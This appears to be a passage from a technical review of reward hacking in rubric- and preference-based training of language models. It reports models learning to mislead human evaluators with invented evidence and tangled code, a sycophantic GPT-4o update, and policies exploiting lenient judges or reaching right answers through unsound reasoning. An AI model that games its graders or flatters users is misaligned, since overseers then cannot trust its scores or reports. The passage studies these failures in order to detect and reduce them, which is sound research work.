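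Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were correct. The false positive rate here is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
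| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People usually quote the rises of 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 points in the last. With the task-specific reward, readers' overall error rate reached 58.5 per cent, worse than guessing. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

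These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and later work has weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this behaviour. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage. Under those conditions, a policy can learn to write convincing answers even though it can hardly learn which answers are correct.

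Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they put the missing-text problems back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, however. They did not rerun the human study or retrain the programming model.

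The critique mostly concerns how the models became persuasive. The human evaluators had the passage and still accepted many more wrong answers after the models were trained. This is still evidence about raters under time pressure, and it matters for rubrics because a policy is in much the same position when its training judge lacks access to the relevant facts. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and the amount of misleading language, but it does not replicate the human study.

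### An update that users liked

A preference test can also fail because it has the same bias as the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

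Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model and the company tracked their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some of the expert testers, experienced staff who talk to each model at length before launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off. Some also worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in that testing. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the model because it gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns.

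The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward, because both depended on what users liked in the moment. Users' approval and the reward could rise together, so there might be no gap between them to reveal the problem.

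The case shows that a few informed objections can contain information that a large average lacks. It doesn't show that expert testers are right whenever they disagree with users. OpenAI published this account because the launch went wrong, and it gives no count of launches where testers had similar doubts and nothing went wrong. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

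### How often experts agree, and what noise does

Even experts disagree about which report is better. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had 16 experts compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Any two experts agreed on 71.4 per cent of pairs, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.428. Agreement was highest on law and lowest on the arts. The reports in each pair were close in quality because Lv and colleagues kept the two best for each query, so agreement should be higher when one answer is plainly worse.

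Human graders also disagree when they mark law exams. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each script. The highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

If the disagreement is random error, its effect on a win rate is easy to work out. Let $w$ be the true share of prompts on which the checkpoint's answer is better, and suppose each rater gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$, whichever answer is better. The observed win rate is

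$$w_{\text{obs}} = w(1-e) + (1-w)e = e + (1-2e)w$$

With a true win rate of 30 per cent and an error rate of 0.2, raters correctly favour the checkpoint on 24 per cent of prompts and wrongly favour it on another 14, so the observed rate is 38 per cent. Solving for $w$ undoes the damage:

$$w = \frac{w_{\text{obs}} - e}{1 - 2e} = \frac{0.38 - 0.2}{0.6} = 0.30$$

The correction divides by 0.6, which also widens the margin of error. With 300 pairs, the margin grows from 5.5 points to about 9, even if the error rate is known exactly. But this kind of noise pulls a win rate towards 50 per cent and never past it, so careless raters can hide a fall in quality but cannot make a better policy lose, apart from sampling error.

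We can estimate the raters' error rate, $e$, from how often they agree. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. An agreement rate of 0.714 therefore gives an error rate of about 0.17.

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4 per cent, the rate at which two experts agree, as a practical upper limit on how accurately any model trained on their labels could predict those labels. If the experts disagree because of random errors, that limit is too low. Each label is a majority vote of three experts and would be right about 92 per cent of the time, so a perfect judge would match the labels that often. If the experts want different things from a report, there may be no single right verdict to predict, and this calculation doesn't apply.

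### Errors that lean one way

The correction fails when raters' errors favour one side. Suppose raters wrongly choose the checkpoint on half of the prompts where the base model's answer is better, because the checkpoint's faults are well hidden, but make the opposite mistake only 10 per cent of the time. With a true win rate of 30 per cent, the observed rate is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.62$$

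A policy that got worse now appears to have improved. Correcting for random error makes the result more misleading, raising 62 per cent to 70. Agreement between raters doesn't reveal the problem either, because raters who all fall for the same trick agree with each other. The results of Wen and colleagues suggest that training can increase this kind of error, so an error rate measured on the base model's answers may be badly wrong for a later checkpoint.

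Asking raters to explain their choices is a weak safeguard. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between two chatbot answers and then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They didn't notice the swap in 91 per cent of 200 such trials, and many justified the choice they had not made. Dropping unreliable raters can also change the results. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from ratings of harmfulness, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

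Bias towards surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, is easy to test for. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors on such features alone and tested them on human votes from MT-Bench, a benchmark that compares chatbot answers. The predictors matched 67.4 per cent of the votes, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

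People may have voted for longer, tidier answers because those answers were also better, rather than because of their length or formatting. Chen and colleagues consider a preference for length one possible explanation, but their data cannot confirm it. Patterns learned on one dataset also transferred poorly to the others they could test, so a predictor based on such features has to be fitted to the votes in question. If the predictor reproduces those votes nearly as well as a second rater does, the votes provide little independent evidence about content.

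### Deciding which measure to believe

A gap between score and preference is evidence against the score when raters prefer the base model, had time to read both answers, and could see the relevant faults by reading, such as padding, evasion or a missing recommendation. Random error cannot produce a clear majority against a trained model that is actually better, so the main alternative explanation is that raters share a dislike of its style. If they still prefer the base model when the answers are similar in length, and a predictor that uses only surface features explains little of that preference, the problem is more likely in the rubric or its judge.

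When scores and raters disagree about something the raters could not check, the score deserves more trust. Suppose a criterion requires the correct drug dose, the training judge has the reference answer, and raters with three minutes and no reference prefer a fluent answer with the wrong dose. The score is more trustworthy about the dose, however large the majority against it, but it may still be wrong about the rest of the answer.

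Experts or checking tools are needed to settle the matter when neither the judge nor the raters could verify the content, or when the reward and the preference test share a source, as in OpenAI's case. This is true even when scores and preferences agree. The experts need the source documents, enough time and, for code, a proper set of tests. They should check at least a random sample of votes on each side, taken from the suspect checkpoint.

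Suppose raters favour the checkpoint on 62 per cent of 300 prompts. Experts recheck 50 of the votes for it and 50 of the votes against it, and find that its answer really was better in 22 of the first group and 4 of the second. The corrected win rate is

$$0.62 \times \frac{22}{50} + 0.38 \times \frac{4}{50} = 0.30$$

The margin of error is about 9 points, so 100 careful judgements are enough to overturn the apparent win. This method doesn't assume that raters' errors are random, but it does assume that the experts' verdicts are correct. If experts with time and sources still split almost evenly on most pairs, the answers probably differ in ways that people value differently, so a single win rate is the wrong summary.

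## What does a stronger judge reveal when it applies the same rubric?

A rubric-free comparison can't separate judge error from rubric omission. To isolate judge error, researchers have a stronger model, the reference judge, grade the same answers to the same prompts against the same rubric. Both scores then come from the same criteria and weights, so anything the rubric leaves out affects them equally. With $R^*$ again for the score that an error-free judge would give,

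$$R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{ref}} = (R_{\text{train}} - R^*) - (R_{\text{ref}} - R^*)$$

The difference between the two scores is the training judge's error minus the reference judge's error, since true quality and rubric omissions cancel out. If the reference judge makes few errors, or makes the same ones throughout training, changes in the difference reflect changes in the training judge's error. Most doubts about the method concern whether the reference judge meets this condition.

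### Three measures of disagreement

The score gap is the average of $R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{ref}}$ over a set of answers. In the bicarbonate example, the dose-free answer has a gap of 5/15, or 0.33, because it received five points it hadn't earned. The padded answer has a gap of zero, however bad the padding is.

The gap is a net figure, so wrongly given credit and wrongly refused credit offset each other. The over-credited share counts only wrongly given credit, as the fraction of all criteria that the training judge marks as met and the reference judge marks as not met. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) recommends reporting the two errors separately, because wrongly given credit can reinforce bad answers, while wrongly refused credit mostly slows learning. This difference is smaller in GRPO, where refusing credit to a good answer also makes the worse answers in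 its group look better.

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know what training was teaching the policy at each stage, so they looked only at criteria that had just gained credit. Their exploitation rate is

$$X_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, F_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

where the sums run over the criteria of all the evaluation prompts. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one, and $F_k$ is 1 if every reference judge now rejects it. If three criteria with weights 5, 4 and 1 have just gained credit and all the reference judges reject only the second, the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40 per cent. A false credit that divides the reference judges does not count, so Mahmoud and colleagues regard the rate as a lower bound.

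### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues chose their two training judges by comparing candidates with a panel of their three rubric-free raters, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from different model families. The candidates and panel members all graded the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, using the same instructions. The table compares each training judge with the panel's majority vote.

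| Training judge | Domain | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Each row adds up to about 100, so the error figures are shares of all criteria. They therefore understate how often the weak judge passes a criterion that the policy failed. In science, the untrained policy earned only about 30 per cent of the available points by the panel's count, so wrong credit on 19.8 per cent of all criteria means GPT-4o-mini passed more than a quarter of those the policy had failed.

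Each row is one of the four training runs described earlier, which differed only in the judge and the prompts. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the policy's answers to 300 held-back prompts. With the weak judge, the training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 but was 0.360 at step 450. The exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close and the exploitation rate did not trend upward. It stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science.

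To check this outside the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the medical policies on HealthBench. The weak-judge policy peaked at 29.3 per cent at step 200 and fell to 27.7 by step 450, while the strong-judge policy reached 31.9 by step 350 and stayed roughly level. Both finished well above the untrained model's 21.4. By any rubric-based measure, then, the weak-judge policy stopped improving and declined slightly, but remained better than the untrained model. The rubric-free raters found a much larger loss, of more than two points out of seven, which a stronger judge can't detect if the rubric has no criterion for it.

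False credit also rose when the policy was larger. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, so they were learning more medicine while also receiving false credit.

### How judges give false credit

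Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it, and sorted them into three types. One criterion in the medical rubrics requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The last column gives invented answers that show how each type of error could arise on that criterion.

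| What the judge does | Share of cases | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Says that plasma increases more than red cells, but never mentions dilution |
| Treats unstated content as stated | 34.6% | Says that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy, which leaves the judge to supply the reason |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | Says that pregnancy changes the blood, which is the right topic but not the required claim |

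The most common specific error, at 32.9 per cent of cases, was overlooking one of two or more required conditions. Rubric writers could prevent many of these errors by splitting compound criteria so that the judge has to give a verdict on each part. It is harder to stop a judge from crediting content it has inferred, because an informed reader fills gaps without noticing. A policy can exploit this by mentioning everything around a point without stating it.

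The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of types barely changed between judges, across domains or over training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of grading by rubric. They may be right, but the sorting procedure could also have made the mix look uniform. GPT-5.4, one of the three panel members, wrote a sentence on each case explaining why the training judge had failed, and a smaller model sorted the sentences. The instructions presupposed that the training judge was at fault, so they didn't allow for cases where the panel was too strict.

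### Why a high exploitation rate proves little

A policy that is truly improving can have an exploitation rate of 39 per cent at the first measurement, even if it has learned nothing about the training judge's weaknesses. Suppose that the judge has refused credit on 100 criteria. By the next checkpoint the policy meets 10 of them, and the judge credits all 10. Because the wording of the answers has changed, the judge also wrongly passes 10 per cent of the other 90. Of the 19 new credits, 9 are false, which gives an exploitation rate of 47 per cent.

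The level of the exploitation rate therefore depends on how error-prone the judge is and how fast the policy is learning, as well as on any hacking. Only a rise over training can point to hacking, and even a rise can have another cause. Suppose learning slows, and the policy truly meets only 2 of the next 100 criteria. The same judge wrongly passes 10 per cent of the other 98, so 9.8 of its 11.8 new credits are false on average. The exploitation rate rises from 47 to 83 per cent with no change in the judge's error rate. Learning did slow in the weak-judge runs, so this effect may account for some of the rise from 39 to 65 per cent.

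If the training judge's error rate stays the same, about as many old false credits disappear between checkpoints as new ones appear. The over-credited share then stays roughly level, and the training score stops rising once real learning stops. In the weak-judge runs, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, which constant random error can't explain. Unless the panel's own errors changed, the training judge's errors must have become more frequent or added more to the training score on average.

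A judge can make more errors even if the policy has not discovered a trick. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which a model judged answers from progressively stronger models. The judge correctly rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from the weaker models but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger ones, although nobody had trained those models against it. A policy whose mistakes become more plausible could gain false credit in the same way. If its score rises while the quality of its answers stays the same, it still meets the definition of hacking, but the answers may contain no distinctive trick for a reader to find.

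### Two scores that move apart

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues followed a similar procedure with one reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the policy's answers to the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench that shares no prompts with the training data. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2 per cent. By step 600, Claude's score had fallen to about 28 per cent while GPT-4o-mini's had reached 72 per cent, and the gap between them had widened from 29 to 44 points.

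In a criterion-by-criterion comparison at step 600, GPT-4o-mini passed 87.7 per cent of the criteria and Claude passed 48.7 per cent. GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude rejected 41.5 per cent of all criteria, while the reverse happened for only 2.5 per cent, so almost all of the disagreement came from the training judge being more lenient. The score Claude gave fell far more steeply in science, dropping about 22 points from its peak of 67.5. By then, every science answer was running into the length limit.

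The better judge did not supply the reward because of its cost. At the prices Yang and colleagues list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini per input token and 25 times as much per output token. A training run needs a grade for every answer at every step, whereas an evaluation only occasionally needs grades for a sample of answers. Cost is also one reason Mahmoud and colleagues developed a signal from the policy's own log-probabilities, which needs no second judge.

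The remedy in *Rubric Dropout* is to leave a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria out of the reward at each step. All answers to a prompt face the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable, but the policy can't rely on any single criterion. When Yang and colleagues dropped half the criteria, the average reference score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. The over-credited share fell from 40.4 to 37.2 per cent in medicine and from 37.3 to 29.5 per cent in science. But the best medical score at any point in training hardly changed (31.5 per cent, compared with 31.2 without dropout). In medicine the method mostly reduced the later decline, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked about as well.

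### Can a biased judge produce the same pattern?

The argument of Yang and colleagues that a constant shift can't make two judges' curves diverge also holds for a more realistic kind of fixed error. Suppose a judge wrongly credits a share $a$ of unmet criteria and wrongly refuses a share $b$ of met ones. If the answers truly meet a share $m$ of the criteria, the expected share that the judge credits is

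$$S = a + (1 - a - b)\,m$$

Gupta and Joshi give this formula for graders that mark whole answers right or wrong. As long as $a + b$ is less than 1, $S$ rises and falls with $m$. The scores from two judges with fixed error rates must therefore move in the same direction, apart from sampling noise, though possibly by different amounts.

Two judges' scores can rise by different amounts without any hacking, so a widening gap is weaker evidence of hacking than scores that move in opposite directions. Suppose the training judge makes no errors and the reference judge overlooks 30 per cent of met criteria. If the policy improves from meeting 20 per cent of the criteria to meeting 50 per cent, the training score rises from 20 to 50 and the reference score from 14 to 35. The gap grows from 6 to 15 points even though the policy has only improved. The runs of Yang and colleagues provide the stronger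 evidence, because one score fell while the other rose.

The formula also assumes that a judge errs at the same rates on every kind of criterion. Suppose a policy gains on formatting criteria and loses on factual ones, and the training judge grades formatting reliably but misses most factual errors, while the reference judge has the opposite weakness. The two judges' total scores can then move in opposite directions even though neither judge's error rates change. Reporting scores by type of criterion reveals this. Yang and colleagues reported scores this way and found that dropout improved Claude's pass rates most on demanding content, such as comparisons and limitations in science, and less on generic requirements.

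The argument fails altogether if the reference judge's errors change with style or length. Suppose that answers truly meet 40 per cent of the criteria throughout training but become three times as long, and the reference judge starts to miss a quarter of the criteria they meet. Its score falls from 40 to 30. If the training judge also starts to give long answers slightly higher scores, the two judges' scores diverge as they would if the policy had got worse.

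Judges differ in how they respond to length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), several models tended to prefer an answer padded with filler, while Claude leaned towards the shorter version and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Penalizing filler is reasonable when choosing the better answer, but it is an error when checking only whether an answer states a particular fact. This matters because Claude was the reference judge in the runs of Yang and colleagues. However, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench. Both tests had judges choose between whole answers, and neither used answers from a rubric-trained policy, so neither settles whether length biases criterion-by-criterion grading.

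There is some evidence that length alone did not cause the divergence. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, answers became 2.8 times as long, but the panel's score and the training score stayed close together. If length made the panel much stricter, a gap should have opened there too, unless GPT-OSS-120B became stricter in the same way. Yang and colleagues also read answers from late in their ordinary runs and found mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which is direct evidence, independent of any judge, that the writing got worse.

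Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a known bias to a judge's score, a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The gap between the scores with and without the bonus is therefore exactly half the share of answers with that feature, and drift in the original judge can't affect it. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In one, a policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before training. Another policy learned to insert particular words for the bonus and scored 44.4, still above the untrained model. A known judge bias can therefore make scores diverge and do real damage, but the damage can be much smaller than the gap suggests.

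In an ordinary run, the reference judge also needs checking. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's two error rates on the policy's own answers at both the start and the end of training. Suppose experts recheck one criterion from each of 400 early answers and 400 late ones, and find that the reference judge is wrong on about 10 per cent of each set. The margin of error on the change in its error rate would be about 4 percentage points. If the gap had widened by 15 points, drift in the reference judge could then be ruled out as the whole explanation.

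### Errors that several judges share

A panel protects against one judge's peculiarities, but only if its members make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. Each judge was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The standard formula for the number of independent judges to which $n$ correlated ones are equivalent is

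$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 3/2.12, or about 1.4 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. Together, the nine verdicts gave about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Even their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong.

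These tasks differ from grading criteria, so the exact figures may not carry over to the panel of Mahmoud and colleagues. But their own comparison with human experts also suggests that the panel members' errors overlap. On about 3,200 medical verdicts, the three members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy on passes and on fails. The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5, within that range. Noise in the experts' labels may lower all these figures, but unanimity should have raised the score if the members' errors were largely independent.

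In the same comparison, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, level with the panel, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The panel is therefore no more accurate than the strong training judge by the experts' standard, at least on answers from untrained models, so some of the 15 to 28 per cent of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The weak judge's disadvantage on ordinary answers was fairly small, but it led to a large difference in training. A modest number of errors can do a lot of harm once a policy learns to produce the answers that trigger them.

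Errors that judges share can inflate the measured exploitation rate or hide exploitation. If the panel members are all too strict about the same thing, they unanimously reject valid credits, and the exploitation rate is no longer a lower bound. If the same trick works on both the training judge and the panel, no gap appears. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports bad answers whose scores rose with both the training judge and the reference judge, because the policy had learned to exploit both. A gap that opens during training is therefore stronger evidence of hacking than the lack of a gap is evidence against it.

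### One run for each setting

Nearly all the results above come from single training runs, and the margins of error that Mahmoud and colleagues calculated account only for the choice of prompts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted, so a single run could have shown either a collapse or none.

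Yang and colleagues ran one dropout setting twice, training a 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine with half the criteria dropped. The first run had an average late reference score of 26.2 per cent, compared with 23.2 for ordinary training, but the second averaged only 23.1. The gain of 1.9 points for the 8-billion-parameter policy in medicine is smaller than the 3.1-point difference between these two runs, so it could easily be chance. The gain of 7 points in science is harder to dismiss as chance.

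The finding that scores rise and then fall has more support, because it recurred at all three model sizes and in both domains. The fall was much larger in science, where the average late score was 16 to 22 points below the peak, than in medicine, where it was 3 to 5 points below. The peak is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, so it slightly overstates the best level each policy reached. That could account for some of the decline in medicine, but not for the decline in science.

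The contrast between weak and strong judges also rests on few runs. Including the two larger policies, Mahmoud and colleagues saw the exploitation rate rise in all four weak-judge runs and in neither of the two strong-judge runs. If the judge made no difference and four of the six runs were going to show a rise anyway, the chance that those four would be the weak-judge runs is 1 in 15. The contrast is plausible, and the HealthBench scores support it in medicine, but a few more seeds for each judge would make the case much stronger.

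## Does the stated reasoning support the answer?

A stronger judge can apply a criterion correctly and still miss a fault if the criterion covers only the result. Suppose an answer to the bicarbonate prompt reaches the right total of 780 mEq through two errors that cancel out. Any judge that checks only the total will credit it, however capable the judge is. To find the errors, a grader has to check whether the working leads to the result. Most of the evidence on this comes from mathematics, where researchers know the right answer in advance and can examine the reasoning separately.

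### How a wrong derivation earns full reward

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model trained only on final answers. In the problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model undid the individual moves correctly but counted each move as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still right because every two rounds return the point to where it started.

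This also happens outside mathematics. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that chose the right option in a question about magnets after mistaking two south poles facing each other in the picture for a north and a south pole.

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives solutions with flawed reasoning and a right answer the same score as sound ones. Suppose GRPO compares four solutions to a problem, where one is right with sound reasoning, one is right by luck and two are wrong. Their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the algorithm reinforces the lucky reasoning as strongly as the sound reasoning. It also discourages a careful derivation with an error in its last line as strongly as it discourages nonsense.

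Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this does less harm than it seems to, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Let $p$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for unsound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

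$$\bar A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training favours sound reasoning on average. With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the averages are +0.97 and −0.24.

Despite those averages, 57 per cent of the right answers in this example rest on unsound reasoning, and each of them has an advantage of +1.18. The averages also combine many kinds of unsound reasoning, some of which succeed far more often than others. A rare shortcut that finds the right answer 95 per cent of the time would have an average advantage of +1.07, higher than the figure for sound reasoning, so training would favour the shortcut. Wen, Liu and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail in this way.

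They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on final answers alone and had another model check its reasoning. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose throughout training. After about 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those solutions still contained flaws. The answer score could therefore no longer be used to measure how much the reasoning still needed to improve.

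### The verified pass rate

Researchers often let a model attempt a problem several times. The ordinary pass rate at $K$ attempts is the chance that at least one attempt has the right answer. The verified pass rate is the chance that at least one attempt has both the right answer and a sound derivation. If a model has written $G$ solutions to a problem, of which $C$ have the right answer and $D$ are also sound, the two rates are

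$$\text{pass}@K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{verified pass}@K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

Each fraction is the chance that $K$ solutions drawn from the $G$ include no success. If four of ten solutions have the right answer, and only one of those four also has sound reasoning, the two rates are 40 and 10 per cent at $K = 1$, 93 and 40 per cent at $K = 4$, and both 100 per cent at $K = 10$. The gap depends on $K$, so a comparison between two checkpoints has to use the same $K$.

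As with two judges' scores, a widening gap between the ordinary and verified pass rates doesn't by itself show hacking. If training raises the share of right answers from 20 to 60 per cent and half of them are sound throughout, the gap at one attempt grows from 10 to 30 points, but the number of sound solutions also triples. A result matches the definition of hacking when the ordinary pass rate rises while the verified rate stays flat or falls. It also helps to report the unsound share of right answers, $1 - D/C$, which stays at one half in this example.

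The choice of rate can change the conclusion about a training method. Wen, Liu and colleagues compared a trained model with its base model on AIME, an American math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Given enough attempts, the base model matched the trained model's ordinary pass rate, which suggested that training had added nothing new. But the trained model's verified rate stayed higher at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

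### Six kinds of unsound success

To see what goes wrong in unsound solutions, Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on final answers and collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of error types. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then checked the solutions and revised the list. They sorted 131 unsound successes into six types.

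| Kind | Illustration | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero, and it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declares a rule for every $n$, which happens to hold | 21 |
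| Unexplained jump ("miracle step") | Solves a wrong equation to get $x = -827$, then writes the correct $x = 73$ on the next line | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds $x = -5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These errors differ in seriousness. One extra line would repair a division by $x$, and a teacher might take off a single mark for it. That wouldn't repair a coincidence or an unexplained jump, which together make up 43 of the 131. So a high count of unsound successes can come from untidy working as well as from a model that gets answers without solving the problems.

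Larger models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the small model's reasoning had been unsound every time it got the right answer, and gave them to leading models of 2025. Annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The o4-mini count may be too high, because its solutions were so terse that annotators had trouble following them.

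### Did the model remember the answer?

Mang and colleagues suspect that many unexplained jumps occur because the model can already produce the answer, perhaps because the problem was in its training data. To test this, they made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83 per cent of the problems with unexplained jumps, compared with 63 per cent for the other unsound successes.

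The difference fits their suspicion but is weak evidence of memory. Even if all 21 jumps and all 110 other cases came from different problems, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 18 points, and repeated problems would widen it. An answer could also appear among 64 candidates without the model having remembered it. For one AIME problem with the answer 809, the list also contained 807, 808 and 810, along with 1,012 and 1,350, which are too large to be AIME answers. That looks more like estimation than recall of one particular number.

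Blind guessing can't explain the result, since 64 random numbers between 0 and 999 would include the answer only 6.4 per cent of the time. But a model could use the numbers in a problem to narrow the range without having seen the answer. Mang and colleagues call the link with memorisation correlational.

Wen, Liu and colleagues tested a base model on AIME 2025, which took place after the model had finished training. The model still reached right answers without sound derivations, so recall of published answers can't account for all such successes. Whatever the cause, if a model can often reach the answer without relying on its written reasoning, rewarding the answer alone will reinforce that shortcut.

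### Rewarding the whole derivation

Mang and colleagues tried to fix this by grading the reasoning with a rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, targeting the six kinds of error, and scored sample solutions. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce those scores, and its scores then served as the reward. The table compares the resulting policy with one trained on answers alone, at 1,024 attempts on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

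| | Reward for the answer | Reward for the derivation |
|---|---|---|
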